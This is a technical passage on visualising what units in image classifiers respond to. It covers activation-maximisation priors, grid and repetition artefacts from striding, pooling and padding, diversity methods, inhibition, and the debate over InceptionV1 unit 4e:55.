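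*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* uses MACO to visualise groups of neurons, and overstates the method's effect when it says that a constant magnitude keeps the image within the distribution of natural images. Natural magnitudes with random phases produce something like a picture of clouds. The constraint can also exclude the correct image. If a unit detects only regular stripes, the correct image consists of stripes alone, but stripes concentrate their energy in a few frequencies and so can't have the average spectrum of photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image, such as one that reveals a spurious feature, may have to depart from the natural spectrum.

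### A learned generator as prior

A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, search for the best code y instead of the best pixels:

y* = argmax f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖.

Dosovitskiy and Brox had already trained the generator G to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of one layer of CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier. They trained it against a second network, which learned to distinguish its output from real photographs, to make that output more realistic. During activation maximisation, the weights of the generator and the classifier stay fixed, and the gradient passes from the unit through the image to the code. The researchers set λ to 0.005 and limited each number in the code to a range based on the codes of real photographs,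 which improved the images substantially.

Codes from convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while codes from fc6, a later layer where every unit receives input from the whole image, produced coherent objects. The researchers suggest that an fc6 code determines things like the number of robins before the details are filled in.

The images were the most realistic of their time, but their quality fell as the network under study became less like CaffeNet. They were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet-50. Training a new generator for each network takes a lot of computation. Images of faces were also poor. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, and they found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated the neuron, so a convincing image is not evidence of a strong response.

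They tested whether the images reflect the neuron or the generator by training three new networks, each on 1,000 normal ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies. To make the copies, they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled them for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. The same generator then produced shuffled objects, false colours and washed-out detail for the altered classes, and mostly normal pictures for the normal ones.

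So the generator can produce images unlike ordinary photographs when a unit responds to them. But all three alterations were drastic, and the test does not rule out that the generator adds details the unit does not respond to. If a unit responds only to a beak, the generator may still draw the whole bird, because it was trained on photographs in which beaks seldom appear alone.

### The algorithm and one full set of settings

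All these methods share one loop:

1. Choose the target f, and choose what the optimiser will change: pixels, Fourier coefficients, phases or a generator's code. Fill these variables with small random numbers.
2. Compute the image from the variables and limit its pixels to the range the network expects.
3. Apply a random transformation.
4. Run the network, read off f and subtract any penalties.
5. Backpropagate the gradient through the network, the transformation and the parameterisation to the variables.
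6. Update the variables. If blurring is part of the method, blur the image now.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for a set number of steps.
8. Compute the final image without a random transformation, record its activation, and start again from new random numbers.

Park, Kang and colleagues published a full set of settings in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (June 2026). They trained a convolutional network on over 100,000 microscope images of human neurons, some from healthy donors and some carrying mutations linked to Parkinson's disease. The three input channels show nuclei, mitochondria and lysosomes, each stained with its own dye. The target is a feature that a sparse autoencoder computes from the network's activations, averaged over all positions.

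| Setting | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 128 by 128 pixels, three channels | Matches the network's input |
| Starting point | Random Fourier coefficients with a standard deviation of 0.01 | Starts close to a blank image |
| Frequency weights | 1/f^α, where f is the frequency and α is 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 or 1.6 | Favours coarse structure, more so for larger α |
| L2 penalty on the coefficients | Weight 0.0001 | Keeps any wave from becoming too strong |
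| L1 penalty (sum of absolute pixel values) | Weight 0.0001 | Keeps the background dark |
| Pixel limits | −3.5 to 3.5 | Keeps the image within the range the network normally receives |
| Random shift | 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels | Cancels patterns that depend on exact position |
| Random rotation and scaling | Up to 15 degrees either way; 0.9 to 1.1 times | Cancels patterns that depend on exact angle or size |
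| Optimiser | Adam, 2,048 steps | Adapts the step size to each coefficient |
| Step size | 40 at first, then falling along a cosine curve | Allows large changes early and fine adjustments late |
| Soft gate | Sigmoid with temperature 10 | Gives the optimiser a gradient to follow |

The autoencoder's gate turns each feature fully on or off at a threshold, so a small change to the image usually has no effect on the gate and its gradient is zero. Park and colleagues replaced the gate with a smooth S-shaped curve during optimisation. Anyone who does the same should measure the final activation with the original gate, because the optimiser has maximised a slightly different quantity.

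The exponent α has the most visible effect. In an image 128 pixels wide, the finest horizontal or vertical wave has 64 cycles. Its weight is about a fifth of the weight of a one-cycle wave when α is 0.4, and about 1/780 when α is 1.6. Adam divides each coefficient's gradient by that gradient's recent size, so a wave grows at a rate roughly proportional to its weight, rather than to the square of its weight as in plain gradient ascent.

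Four values of α, four sizes of shift and three random starts give 48 images per feature. A structure that appears across all 48 is unlikely to come from one particular setting. Park and colleagues judged the images by eye and found recognisable cell structures, such as mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus. Not all of the settings suit an ImageNet classifier. Rotating neurons in a dish by 15 degrees loses little because they have no upright position, but many objects in photographs have a usual way up. In the other direction, colour axes learned from ImageNet would make no sense for images of three separate dyes.

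### Natural images and faithful images

Each remedy makes the image more readable by excluding or holding back other images that activate the unit. Fel and colleagues measured the effect on FlexiViT, another vision transformer, by removing parts of each method. The distance in this table compares the synthesised images with real images of the same class, using activations inside the network:

| Method | Distance from real images | Logit |
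|---|---|---|
| MACO with crops and noise | 618 | 5.1 |
| MACO with noise only | 680 | 8.2 |
| MACO with neither | 707 | 11.7 |
| Fourier with transformations | 673 | 3.2 |
| Fourier without transformations | 736 | 12.4 |

Within each method, the logit rises as the images become less realistic. But MACO with crops and noise produces higher logits and more realistic images than the Fourier method with transformations, so a well-chosen constraint can make images more realistic without weakening the response as much.

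The stronger the prior, the harder it is to tell whether the content of an image came from the classifier or from the prior. A noise pattern comes from the classifier, but people can't interpret it. When a generator produces a lifelike bird on a branch, the branch may come from the generator. It therefore helps to compare images made with weak and strong priors. A beak that appears in both probably reflects what the unit detects, but a branch that appears only with the generator needs a separate check, such as measuring the unit's activation on photographs of branches without birds.

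A very high activation doesn't show that an image is representative. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain responses and produced a picture that activated the modelled face area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face. The paper attributes this to the optimiser finding a pattern that drives the model's face-like tuning harder than photographs can, which doesn't mean that the model treats the pattern as a face in any everyday sense.

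### Sampling many images instead of finding the best one

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, a May 2026 proposal, attributes such images to the search for a single maximum. Maximising f(x) − λR(x), where R is any penalty, is equivalent to finding the peak of a probability density proportional to exp(f(x) − λR(x)). The penalty therefore acts as an assumption about which images are common. The L2 penalty corresponds to assuming that each pixel follows a bell curve independently of its neighbours. A typical image drawn from that distribution looks like television static, but the most probable image is uniform grey. An optimiser returns the peak of a distribution, which can be very unlike its typical members when images have thousands of pixels.

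The proposal looks for a whole distribution of images, q. Its average activation must reach a chosen level, and otherwise it must stay as close as possible to p, the distribution of natural images. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q and is zero when the two distributions are identical. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) exp(β f(x)) / Z,

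where β grows with the required activation and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 90 per cent of natural images give a unit an activation of 0, 9 per cent give 1 and 1 per cent give 2. If β is chosen so that exp(β) = 10, the formula multiplies these shares by 1, 10 and 100. After division by Z they become 32, 32 and 36 per cent. Strongly activating images are now common, but the weaker ones have not vanished, as they would if the investigator kept only images above a threshold.

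The researchers compared this rule with a threshold in a two-dimensional toy problem, with the average activation matched at 6. They measured the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in the probability they give to any one set of points. The distance from the natural distribution was 0.31 for their rule and 0.42 for the threshold. When they raised the required activation by 0.08, their distribution moved by 0.015 and the thresholded one by 0.032. Their rule should have some advantage in the first comparison, because it minimises a closely related distance by definition. The difference in stability is more informative for anyone who searches a data set, because a small change in the cut-off can replace many of the selected images.

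Nobody can write down p for real images, so the algorithm EnergyDPS instead uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise over many steps. At each step, EnergyDPS estimates what the finished image will be, computes the gradient of the activation for that estimate and shifts the unfinished image along that gradient. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs further training.

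EnergyDPS was compared with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 sparse features of DINOv3, an image model trained without class labels. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model produce images that activate the feature. All three methods reached similar average activations, between 15.3 and 16.5. On QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, EnergyDPS scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33. Four people who didn't know which method had made which images rated how clearly each set showed a shared concept. They gave EnergyDPS 2.9 out of 4 and the other two about 1.9.

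These results show that the images look better and seem to have a clearer theme, but not that the theme is correct, because the raters did not have to predict which new images would activate a feature. In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers added a second target, agreement with a fixed text prompt, and increased it while keeping the feature's activation at about 16 or 17. The content of the images changed completely. Very different images can therefore produce the same level of activation, and which one appears depends on what else guides the sampler.

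With EnergyDPS, the other influence on the image is the diffusion model. This prior is explicit and models photographs much better than the crude one it replaces, but it is also stronger, so its effect is still hard to separate from the unit's. The researchers acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that matters to the network but looks unnatural to people. EnergyDPS is also slower than optimisation and needs more memory, because every sample takes many denoising steps.

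## Finding and removing repeated patterns and other artefacts

An image optimised for a channel may show the same eye dozens of times, or a fine regular grid over everything else. This repetition has several possible causes. The optimisation target may sum the channel's responses over all positions, so that each extra copy raises the total. Striding and pooling leave a grid pattern in the gradient. The image parameterisation, the penalties and the zero padding at the border can also add patterns. But some units detect a repeating texture, such as honeycomb or knitted fabric, and in those cases the repetition shows what the unit responds to. The images can look much alike whatever the cause, so an investigator needs tests to tell the causes apart.

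### Copies from adding up positions

Activation maximisation can produce stripes when the target is the whole channel of the line filter [−1, 2, −1]. In a small example that shows why, the filter slides along eight pixels joined in a ring, so there is no border. Pixel values lie between −1 and 1, and a ReLU follows the filter.

| Row of pixels | Outputs | Channel total | Best neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
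| 1 −1 −1 −1 −1 −1 −1 −1 | 4 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 −1 1 −1 1 −1 1 −1 | 4 0 4 0 4 0 4 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 1 1 1 −1 −1 −1 −1 | 2 0 0 2 0 0 0 0 | 4 | 2 |

A single bright pixel gives 2 × 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 at its own position and nothing elsewhere. Alternating pixels give 4 at four positions, or 16 in total, but no neuron responds more strongly than it did to the single pixel. The repeated copies appear only because the responses are added up. The last row shows another weakness of the total. It is the same for a wide bar as for a thin line, although the bar activates the best neuron only half as strongly.

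In module 4e of InceptionV1, a channel target sums the activations of 196 neurons. *Feature Visualization* used channel targets for most of its images, so the repetition in those widely reproduced images is weak evidence that a unit detects something repetitive.

Squaring the responses before adding them, as the DeepDream target does, also favours repetition. Saxe and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, analysed units that pool one filter's squared responses over many positions. On a ring of n pixels, the total is

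Σ h(i)² = (1/n) Σ |W(k)|² |X(k)|²,

where X(k) is the strength of the wave with k cycles in the image and W(k) is the factor by which the filter multiplies that wave. If the norm of the image is limited, the best image puts all its energy into the wave with the largest factor. For [−1, 2, −1] on eight pixels, the factor is 0 for a uniform row, 2 for two cycles and 4 for alternating pixels, so the best image is again stripes.

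This argument doesn't depend on training. Almost any filter amplifies one wave more than the others, and Saxe and colleagues conclude that some architectures of this kind respond most strongly to particular frequencies, wherever they occur in the image, even with random weights.

Class logits raise the same problem when a network averages its last activation maps, because an average is a sum divided by a constant. Zhu and Cangelosi found several ladybugs or butterflies in their images for MobileNet, a small classifier, and took this as a sign that it relies on local features. But MobileNet ends with average pooling, so extra ladybugs would tend to raise the logit anyway. Pooling can't be the whole explanation, because InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2 also average over positions and produced more coherent images in the same study. The difference between the networks therefore supports their interpretation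 better than the ladybugs alone do.

One way to remove repeated patterns is to optimise a single neuron near the centre instead of a whole channel, but this also discards information. A channel image sometimes shows several variants of a motif side by side, at different angles or sizes, and a neuron image usually keeps only one.

Random shifts can partly undo the remedy, because averaging a neuron's activation over shifted images is much the same as averaging the channel over neighbouring positions. In a layer whose neurons are 4 pixels apart, shifts of 0 to 16 pixels cover five positions along each axis, or 25 neurons. For this comparison, the shifts are best switched off or kept smaller than the spacing between neurons.

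Copies can appear even when the target does not sum over positions. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed photographs from the activations of fc7, a late layer of the network VGG-VD-16 in which every unit receives input from the whole image. The reconstructions of a spoonbill and a monkey contained several copies of the animal or its parts at different positions and sizes. They concluded that the original image and a scramble of its parts are equivalent to the deepest layers. If copies remain after a switch to a neuron target in a late layer, the unit may be insensitive to how many there are.

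### Grids from striding and pooling

A filter 3 pixels wide with a stride of 2 covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Away from the ends, it touches pixels alternately once and twice. In two dimensions the counts for rows and columns multiply:

```
1  2  1  2
2  4  2  4
1  2  1  2
2  4  2  4
```

If all the weights are 1 and every output counts equally, these numbers are also the gradient. Some pixels get four times as much gradient as others, even though the filter has no pattern.

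Image generators often use transposed convolution, in which each value in a small grid adds a block of values to a larger one. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced checkerboards in computer-generated images to the uneven overlap of these blocks. Backpropagation through a convolutional layer performs the same operation, so the pattern appears in gradients too.

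The overlap is uneven whenever the filter's width is not a multiple of the stride. InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 both start with 7 by 7 filters and a stride of 2, which cover each interior pixel 9, 12 or 16 times. A range of 9 to 16 is a milder imbalance than 1 to 4.

The gradient can be uneven even when a filter covers every pixel equally often. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2 by 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a stride of 2. It covers every pixel exactly once, but one pixel in four has a gradient of −1 and the rest have 1. For a filter [a, b, c] with a stride of 2, the gradient of the summed outputs before the ReLU alternates between b and a + c. For [−1, 2, −1] these are 2 and −2, so gradient ascent produces stripes. With a stride of 1, the two values would cancel at every interior pixel.

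Each further layer that shrinks the maps adds a coarser grid, so a network that halves its maps five times can leave patterns that repeat every 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. A 1 by 1 filter with a stride of 2 is an extreme case, because it reads only a quarter of the positions and the rest get no gradient through it. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, note that both the ResNet-50 and the ResNet-34 they used contain such filters.

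Max pooling leaves a less regular pattern. In a 2 by 2 window, it passes the whole gradient back to the largest of the four values and nothing to the others, while average pooling passes a quarter to each. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the gradients of a version of ResNet-50 with max pooling between its blocks. The share of high frequencies jumped at each max-pooling step, and the results changed clearly when they used average pooling instead. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, which suggests that the architecture is mainly responsible.

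The grid correctly shows that the network is more sensitive to some pixels than to others, though Odena and colleagues remark that this happens "for no good reason". *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) adds that the gradients used in training contain the same pattern, so it also affects the filters and biases that a network learns. The grid becomes an artefact when someone mistakes it for a pattern that the unit detects in the world.

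### Smoothing out the grid

The direct remedy is to average the gradient over shifts. At each strided layer except the first, *Smooth Deep Saliency* averages four copies of the gradient, shifted by zero or one pixel in each direction. This changes the block of 1s, 2s and 4s above to 2.25 everywhere. The researchers left out the first strided layer because they studied gradients only at hidden layers. Activation maximisation needs the gradient at the pixels, so it would have to include that layer.

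Random shifts of the image have a similar effect over many steps. Odena and colleagues show that DeepDream images have severe artefacts when the network stays in the same position and milder ones when the position changes at every step.

The range of the shifts determines which repeated patterns they suppress. Mahendran and Vedaldi set it to a quarter of the spacing between neighbouring neurons in the target layer, which gives shifts of 0 to 3 pixels for a spacing of 16. Averaging over those four shifts cancels waves that repeat every 2 or 4 pixels, but a wave that repeats every 8 pixels keeps 65 per cent of its strength, and one that repeats every 16 keeps 91 per cent. The wider shifts that *Feature Visualization* recommends also suppress these longer waves.

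Like a strong penalty, smoothing can erase fine detail that the unit detects. For example, one-pixel shifts would completely remove the pattern for a unit that detects stripes one pixel wide. AIhub's *high frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks* (2020) notes that filters whose weights vary smoothly take in negligible high-frequency content. Looking at the first-layer filters is therefore a quick way to judge whether fine detail could matter to a network.

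Smoothing can also hide how the network computes. To measure this, Herdt and colleagues applied the averaging to both the network's forward computation and its gradient. ResNet-34's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.29 to 53.25 per cent, and ResNet-50's from 76.15 to 73.00. Averaging only the gradient leaves the classifier's outputs unchanged, but the optimiser no longer follows the true gradient of the target.

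They also replaced the strided layers with layers that shrink the maps by smooth interpolation, trained to imitate the original outputs. Accuracy hardly changed, at 73.12 and 76.05 per cent. But the replacement networks scored 11.8 per cent higher on average, where lower is better, on a deletion test that greys out pixels in order of their supposed importance and tracks the remaining class probability. The researchers suggest that the original networks rely on fewer pixels because of their striding. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, an investigator who wants to know which pixels a network uses should keep the grid.

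Muzellec and colleagues offer some evidence that the loss is small. They removed high frequencies from the gradient and used the rest to predict how a classifier's output changes when the image changes slightly. The prediction error was close to that of the full gradient and well below that of zero, shuffled or random gradients. This supports filtering for explanations of individual photographs, but it is weaker support for filtering in activation maximisation, where the optimiser takes hundreds of steps in directions chosen to raise the activation, and fine patterns can add up.

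Checking a synthesised image on a second network can give a misleading impression of whether the grid matters. In their 2023 paper, Herdt and colleagues reconstructed animal photographs from the activations of ResNet-50's second stage, then compared the reconstructions with the originals by cosine similarity inside two other networks. In ResNet-34, which also shrinks its maps with strided filters, plain gradient descent scored 0.931, while a version with Fourier parameterisation and one-pixel shifts scored 0.905. In VGG19, which shrinks its maps by max pooling, plain gradient descent scored 0.670 and the other version 0.711. The check is therefore more reliable on a network that shrinks its maps differently from the one used to synthesise the image.

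### Patterns from the image variables and the border

Optimising Fourier coefficients instead of pixels can also cause repetition. Each coefficient controls a wave that crosses the whole image, so a change meant to improve one spot adds ripples everywhere until other coefficients cancel them. The waves also match up at opposite edges, so a shape that runs off the right edge can continue on the left. Optimising pixels avoids both effects but brings back more of the fine noise.

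When the investigator uses a generator, the grid may come from the generator rather than the classifier. Odena and colleagues found patterns that repeated every 2 and 4 pixels when a generator's last two layers used transposed convolution, and only every 2 pixels when just the last layer did. The patterns were visible even before training. They disappeared when every layer first enlarged its input by copying neighbouring values and then applied an ordinary convolution. Smoother ways of enlarging the input may suppress genuine detail. Odena and colleagues had difficulty with bilinear interpolation, perhaps because it resists high frequencies too strongly.

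Penalties can create artefacts too. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that plain total variation produced isolated "spikes" at the points where the network samples the image. Because this penalty does not depend on how abrupt a change is, concentrating the change in a tiny dot with a short outline adds little to it. Squaring the differences removed the spikes but made the image blurrier.

Border effects come from the zeros that convolutional layers add around their inputs. Suppose the earlier filter [−1, 2, −1] is applied with a stride of 1 to a row of pixels with a zero added at each end, instead of to a ring. If the target is the sum of the outputs before the ReLU, an interior pixel's contributions still cancel, but an end pixel lacks one neighbour, so its contributions add up to 2 − 1 = 1. Gradient ascent therefore brightens the two end pixels and leaves the others unchanged. In two dimensions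 this would look like a frame, although nothing in the filter's weights is specific to the border.

The 16-pixel margin in the recipe from *Feature Visualization* is meant to prevent such effects, but it may be too narrow for deep layers. In module 4e of InceptionV1, one cell of padding corresponds to 16 pixels of the image, and several padded layers come before that module. Choosing a central neuron doesn't always help either, because the receptive fields of AlexNet's last layers are 355 pixels wide, wider than the network's input. Cropping off the margin may also remove the feature a unit detects if that feature occurs at the edges of photographs, as a picture frame does.

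### Telling the causes apart

When a unit detects a repeating texture, repetition raises the activation of a single neuron, which it never did for the line filter. For example, a neuron with the weights [1, −1, 1, −1] has an activation of 2 on the pixels 1, −1, 0, 0 and 4 on the pixels 1, −1, 1, −1. The same comparison works on a finished image, by covering all but one of the copies with grey and checking whether the highest activation in the channel's map falls. Covering the copies creates new edges, so a blurred cover is worth trying as well.

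The table lists further tests. The investigator should change one setting at a time and repeat each test from several random starts.

| Test | Result | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise one neuron instead of the channel, without random shifts | Only one copy remains | Sum over positions |
| | Copies remain | Repeating texture, or a late unit insensitive to the number of copies |
| Shift the finished image by one pixel and measure the channel total again | The total drops sharply, then recovers when the shift equals the stride | Striding or pooling |
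| Optimise a larger image | More copies at the same spacing | Sum over positions, or a repeating texture |
| | The same number of ripples, further apart | Fourier parameterisation |
| | The pattern stays at the edge | Padding |
| Switch random transformations off and on | A fine grid appears only when they are off | Striding or pooling |
| | Copies appear only when they are on, with a neuron target | Random shifts |
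| Switch between Fourier coefficients, pixels and a generator | The pattern appears with only one of them | Image parameterisation |
| Randomise the network's weights | The same spacing remains | Architecture or target |
| Compare with dataset examples | Strongly activating photographs contain the repetition, and those with a single copy activate the best neuron less | Repeating texture |

The shift test separates the two numerical examples. With a stride of 1, the alternating row in the ring gives a channel total of 16 wherever it starts. With a stride of 2, the total is 16 when the filter is centred on the bright pixels, 0 after a shift of one pixel, and 16 again after a second shift. An object many pixels wide barely changes under such a shift. But the test is inconclusive for textures as fine as the stride itself, because even a unit that detects them may respond only at certain alignments.

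Changing the image size is easy in networks that end with average pooling. In networks whose last layers take a fixed number of inputs, such as AlexNet, it works only for targets in the convolutional layers. A grid from striding keeps its spacing when the image grows, as do copies from a sum over positions, but the grid's spacing matches the stride at some layer, usually 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels, while the spacing of copies depends mostly on the size of the motif.

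Randomising the weights shows what would appear without training, but not whether striding or a sum over positions causes the repetition, since both produce it in an untrained network. The investigator can compare the spacing and the motif separately between the trained and randomised networks. If the spacing is the same but eyes appear only in the trained network's image, training produced the eyes but not the spacing. Randomising the layers one after another, starting from the last, can also show which layers the pattern depends on.

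When searching for dataset examples, ranking photographs by the highest activation of any neuron in the channel works better than ranking them by the channel's total activation. The total favours repetition in a search, as it does in optimisation, so it ranks photographs of many ladybugs above photographs of one. If a single ladybug produces as high a peak activation as a swarm does, the unit responds to individual ladybugs, even if the optimised image shows many.

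## Covering everything a unit responds to

An optimised image can mislead even without artefacts, because it shows only one way of activating a unit. Gradient ascent stops at a peak of the target f(x), an image where no small change increases f(x), and a unit in a deep layer may have many such peaks. Someone who sees only one may call the unit a cat detector when it responds almost as strongly to cars.

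### One peak among several

Take a unit that reads two earlier features. One measures how much an image looks like a cat face (c), and the other how much it looks like the front of a car (d). Neither value can be negative, and the image has limited contrast, so c² + d² can't exceed 1. The optimised image then depends on how the unit combines the two:

| Unit | Best image | Activation | Other peaks |
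|---|---|---|---|
| max(c, 0.9d) | Cat face only | 1 | Car front only, at 0.9 |
| c + 0.9d | A blend, with c = 0.74 and d = 0.67 | 1.35 | None |

With the first unit, gradient ascent increases whichever term is larger at the start, so a single run shows a cat or a car but never both. If c and d both start at random values from the same range, the car term starts out larger in 45 per cent of runs. But an investigator who keeps only the most strongly activating result will always end up with the cat.

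The second unit has one peak, so every run gives the same hybrid of cat and car. The hybrid contains both features but doesn't show that either one alone would activate the unit. A reader could also wrongly conclude that the unit detects some third object.

### Different starting points and a diversity term

The simplest way to find more peaks is to start from several random images and keep all the results. This works poorly for peaks that few starting images lead to. If one start in 20 leads to a peak, ten starts will miss it 60 per cent of the time, and a 90 per cent chance of finding it takes 45 starts.

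Two images found by activation maximisation may look different yet lie on the same ridge of high activation, rather than on separate peaks. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* found that a simple path usually connects images for which a network gives similar outputs, and that the output changes little along the path.

*Feature Visualization* optimises several images together and penalises them for being alike. For images x₁ to xₙ, the objective is

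Σ f(xᵢ) − λ Σ s(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different images and s measures their similarity. To compute s, the software builds a Gram matrix for each image from the activations of a layer,

G(k,l) = Σ h(p,k) h(p,l),

where p runs over all positions and h(p,k) is the activation of channel k at position p. The entry G(k,l) is large if channels k and l tend to be active in the same places. The similarity s is the cosine similarity of two such matrices, each written out as one long list. The idea comes from style transfer, which uses Gram matrices to describe the texture of a painting.

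Under this measure, moving an eye to another corner of the image doesn't count as diversity, but combining it with different features does. For example, in a layer with two channels and two positions, image A activates channel 1 at the left position and channel 2 at the right. Image B is its mirror image, and image C activates both channels at the left. A and B have a similarity of 1 because their Gram matrices are the same, while A and C have a similarity of 0.71.

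The weight λ has to be chosen carefully. In the next example, a cat image activates the unit at 10, a car image at 9 and an image of an irrelevant texture at 4. The similarity between the cat and the car is 0.3, and between the cat and the texture it is 0.

| Pair of images | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical cats | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| Cat and car | 19 | 18.4 | 13 |
| Cat and texture | 14 | 14 | 14 |

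Without the diversity term, the optimiser produces two cats. A moderate weight replaces one cat with the car, and a large weight replaces the car with a texture that barely activates the unit. *Feature Visualization* describes this problem in practice, where unrelated details such as eyes appear because the images have to differ. It also reports a success, in which the images for a unit in module 5a showed several kinds of ball. A diversity term will produce varied images for any unit if its weight λ is large enough, so the investigator should measure how strongly each image activates the unit separately and discard any that activate it less than ordinary photographs do.

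### Starting from clusters of photographs

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) replaced the random starting image with an average of real ones in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. One of their examples is the unit for the class "grocery store", which has to respond both to rows of produce and to shopfronts. They call each such type of image a facet. Their procedure for a class has five steps:

1. Run the training photographs of the class through the network and record the activations of fc7, a late layer with 4,096 units.
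2. Reduce each list of 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, and then to two with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Start activation maximisation from each of the ten averages.

An average of 15 photographs preserves little more than colours and a rough layout, but this is enough to steer the optimiser towards one facet. The same procedure works for a hidden unit if the investigator starts with the photographs that activate it most.

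The clusters may not match the unit's facets. They come from the activations of a whole layer, so they may separate photographs by a difference that doesn't affect the unit, such as day versus night. The number of clusters is fixed in advance, so a unit with two facets will still get ten images. No cluster can represent a facet that is missing from the data set, which is a reason to keep some runs that start from noise.

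### Photographs from the whole range of activations

The methods so far all look for strong responses, but most of what a unit passes on to later layers may come from moderate ones. The counts below are invented, but they have a typical shape for a unit that is usually inactive:

| Activation | Photographs | Approximate share of total activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45,000 | 0% |
| 0 to 2 | 4,000 | 54% |
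| 2 to 4 | 800 | 32% |
| 4 to 6 | 180 | 12% |
| Above 6 | 20 | 2% |

A grid of the top 20 photographs would cover 2 per cent of this unit's activity. It is better to draw the same number of photographs at random from each activation range, shuffle them, and have someone label them without knowing their activations. The labels show how the mix of content changes as the response weakens.

*Curve Detectors*, a detailed study of the curve units in module 3b, used this approach. It classified photographs at different levels of activation and examined which parts of each photograph caused the response. Weak responses came mostly from edges and angles, which resemble curves and are to be expected from the way the network computes the units' responses. A sample can't rule out an unrelated second function altogether, so the paper claims only that one would have to be rare. If 20 photographs from one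 range of activation contain no cars, cars could still make up as much as 14 per cent of that range, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. With 300 photographs, the limit falls to 1 per cent.

### Minimising images and inhibition

Optimisation can also find the image that lowers a unit's activation most. It has to minimise the value before the ReLU, because the output after the ReLU can't fall below zero. For a linear unit, the result is the negative of the image that activates it most, with light and dark exchanged, so it adds no information, but for a deeper unit it may show different content.

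In most layers a ReLU has already made a unit's inputs zero or positive, so their weighted sum splits into excitation E, from the inputs with positive weights, and inhibition I, from those with negative weights. Leaving out the bias, the value before the ReLU is E − I. A unit that detects pointed shapes might respond like this:

| Image | E | I | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 9 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
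| Snail shell | 1 | 9 | −8 | 0 |
| Grey wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat face framed by a round window | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

A minimising image would look like the snail shell. But inhibition hardly matters for the shell, since the output would rise only from 0 to 1 without it. Inhibition matters much more in the last row, where the output would otherwise be 9.

Hamblin and colleagues (2024) call images like the one in the last row "maximally tense" in *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images*. These images strongly excite and inhibit a feature at the same time, so they show what the network uses inhibition to rule out. The researchers split such an image into a picture of what excites the feature and a picture of what inhibits it. They also built an atlas of the different ways images can excite and inhibit a feature at once. To find candidates in a data set, one can rank its photographs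 by the smaller of E and I.

Hamblin and colleagues point out that superposition complicates the interpretation. If several features share a unit, the network may use inhibition to cancel the unwanted ones, which produces the same pattern of strong excitation and strong inhibition. A tense image may therefore reflect inhibition that keeps the network from confusing similar-looking things, or just interference between unrelated features.

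### Unit 4e:55: cats and cars, or a V shape

The best-known unit with several facets is 4e:55 of InceptionV1. *Feature Visualization* described it in 2017 as a strange mixture of ideas, because optimising with a diversity term produced cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that the cat faces, cat legs and car fronts had something in common, because the optimised images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They suggested superposition instead, since cats and cars seldom appear together.

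This reading became standard. AISafety.info's introductory article *What are polysemantic neurons* uses the unit as its example and repeats that no common feature seems to explain the unit's responses.

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, changed his mind in October 2026. He argued in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the unit responding to cats and cars detects a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and a car seen at an angle comes to a point at the front. According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Cammarata had seen the grid of cat and car images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might show.

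Press reports on the essay give further examples:

| Response of 4e:55 | Images | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Fox faces, V-shaped flames | IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* |
| Activation | Pool tables | Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* |
| Activation | The corner of a pool table, the nose of a bullet train | Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* |
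| No activation | A dobermann's face, a snail's shell | Hindustan Times |
| Inhibition | Rounded shapes | IBTimes UK, Head Topics |

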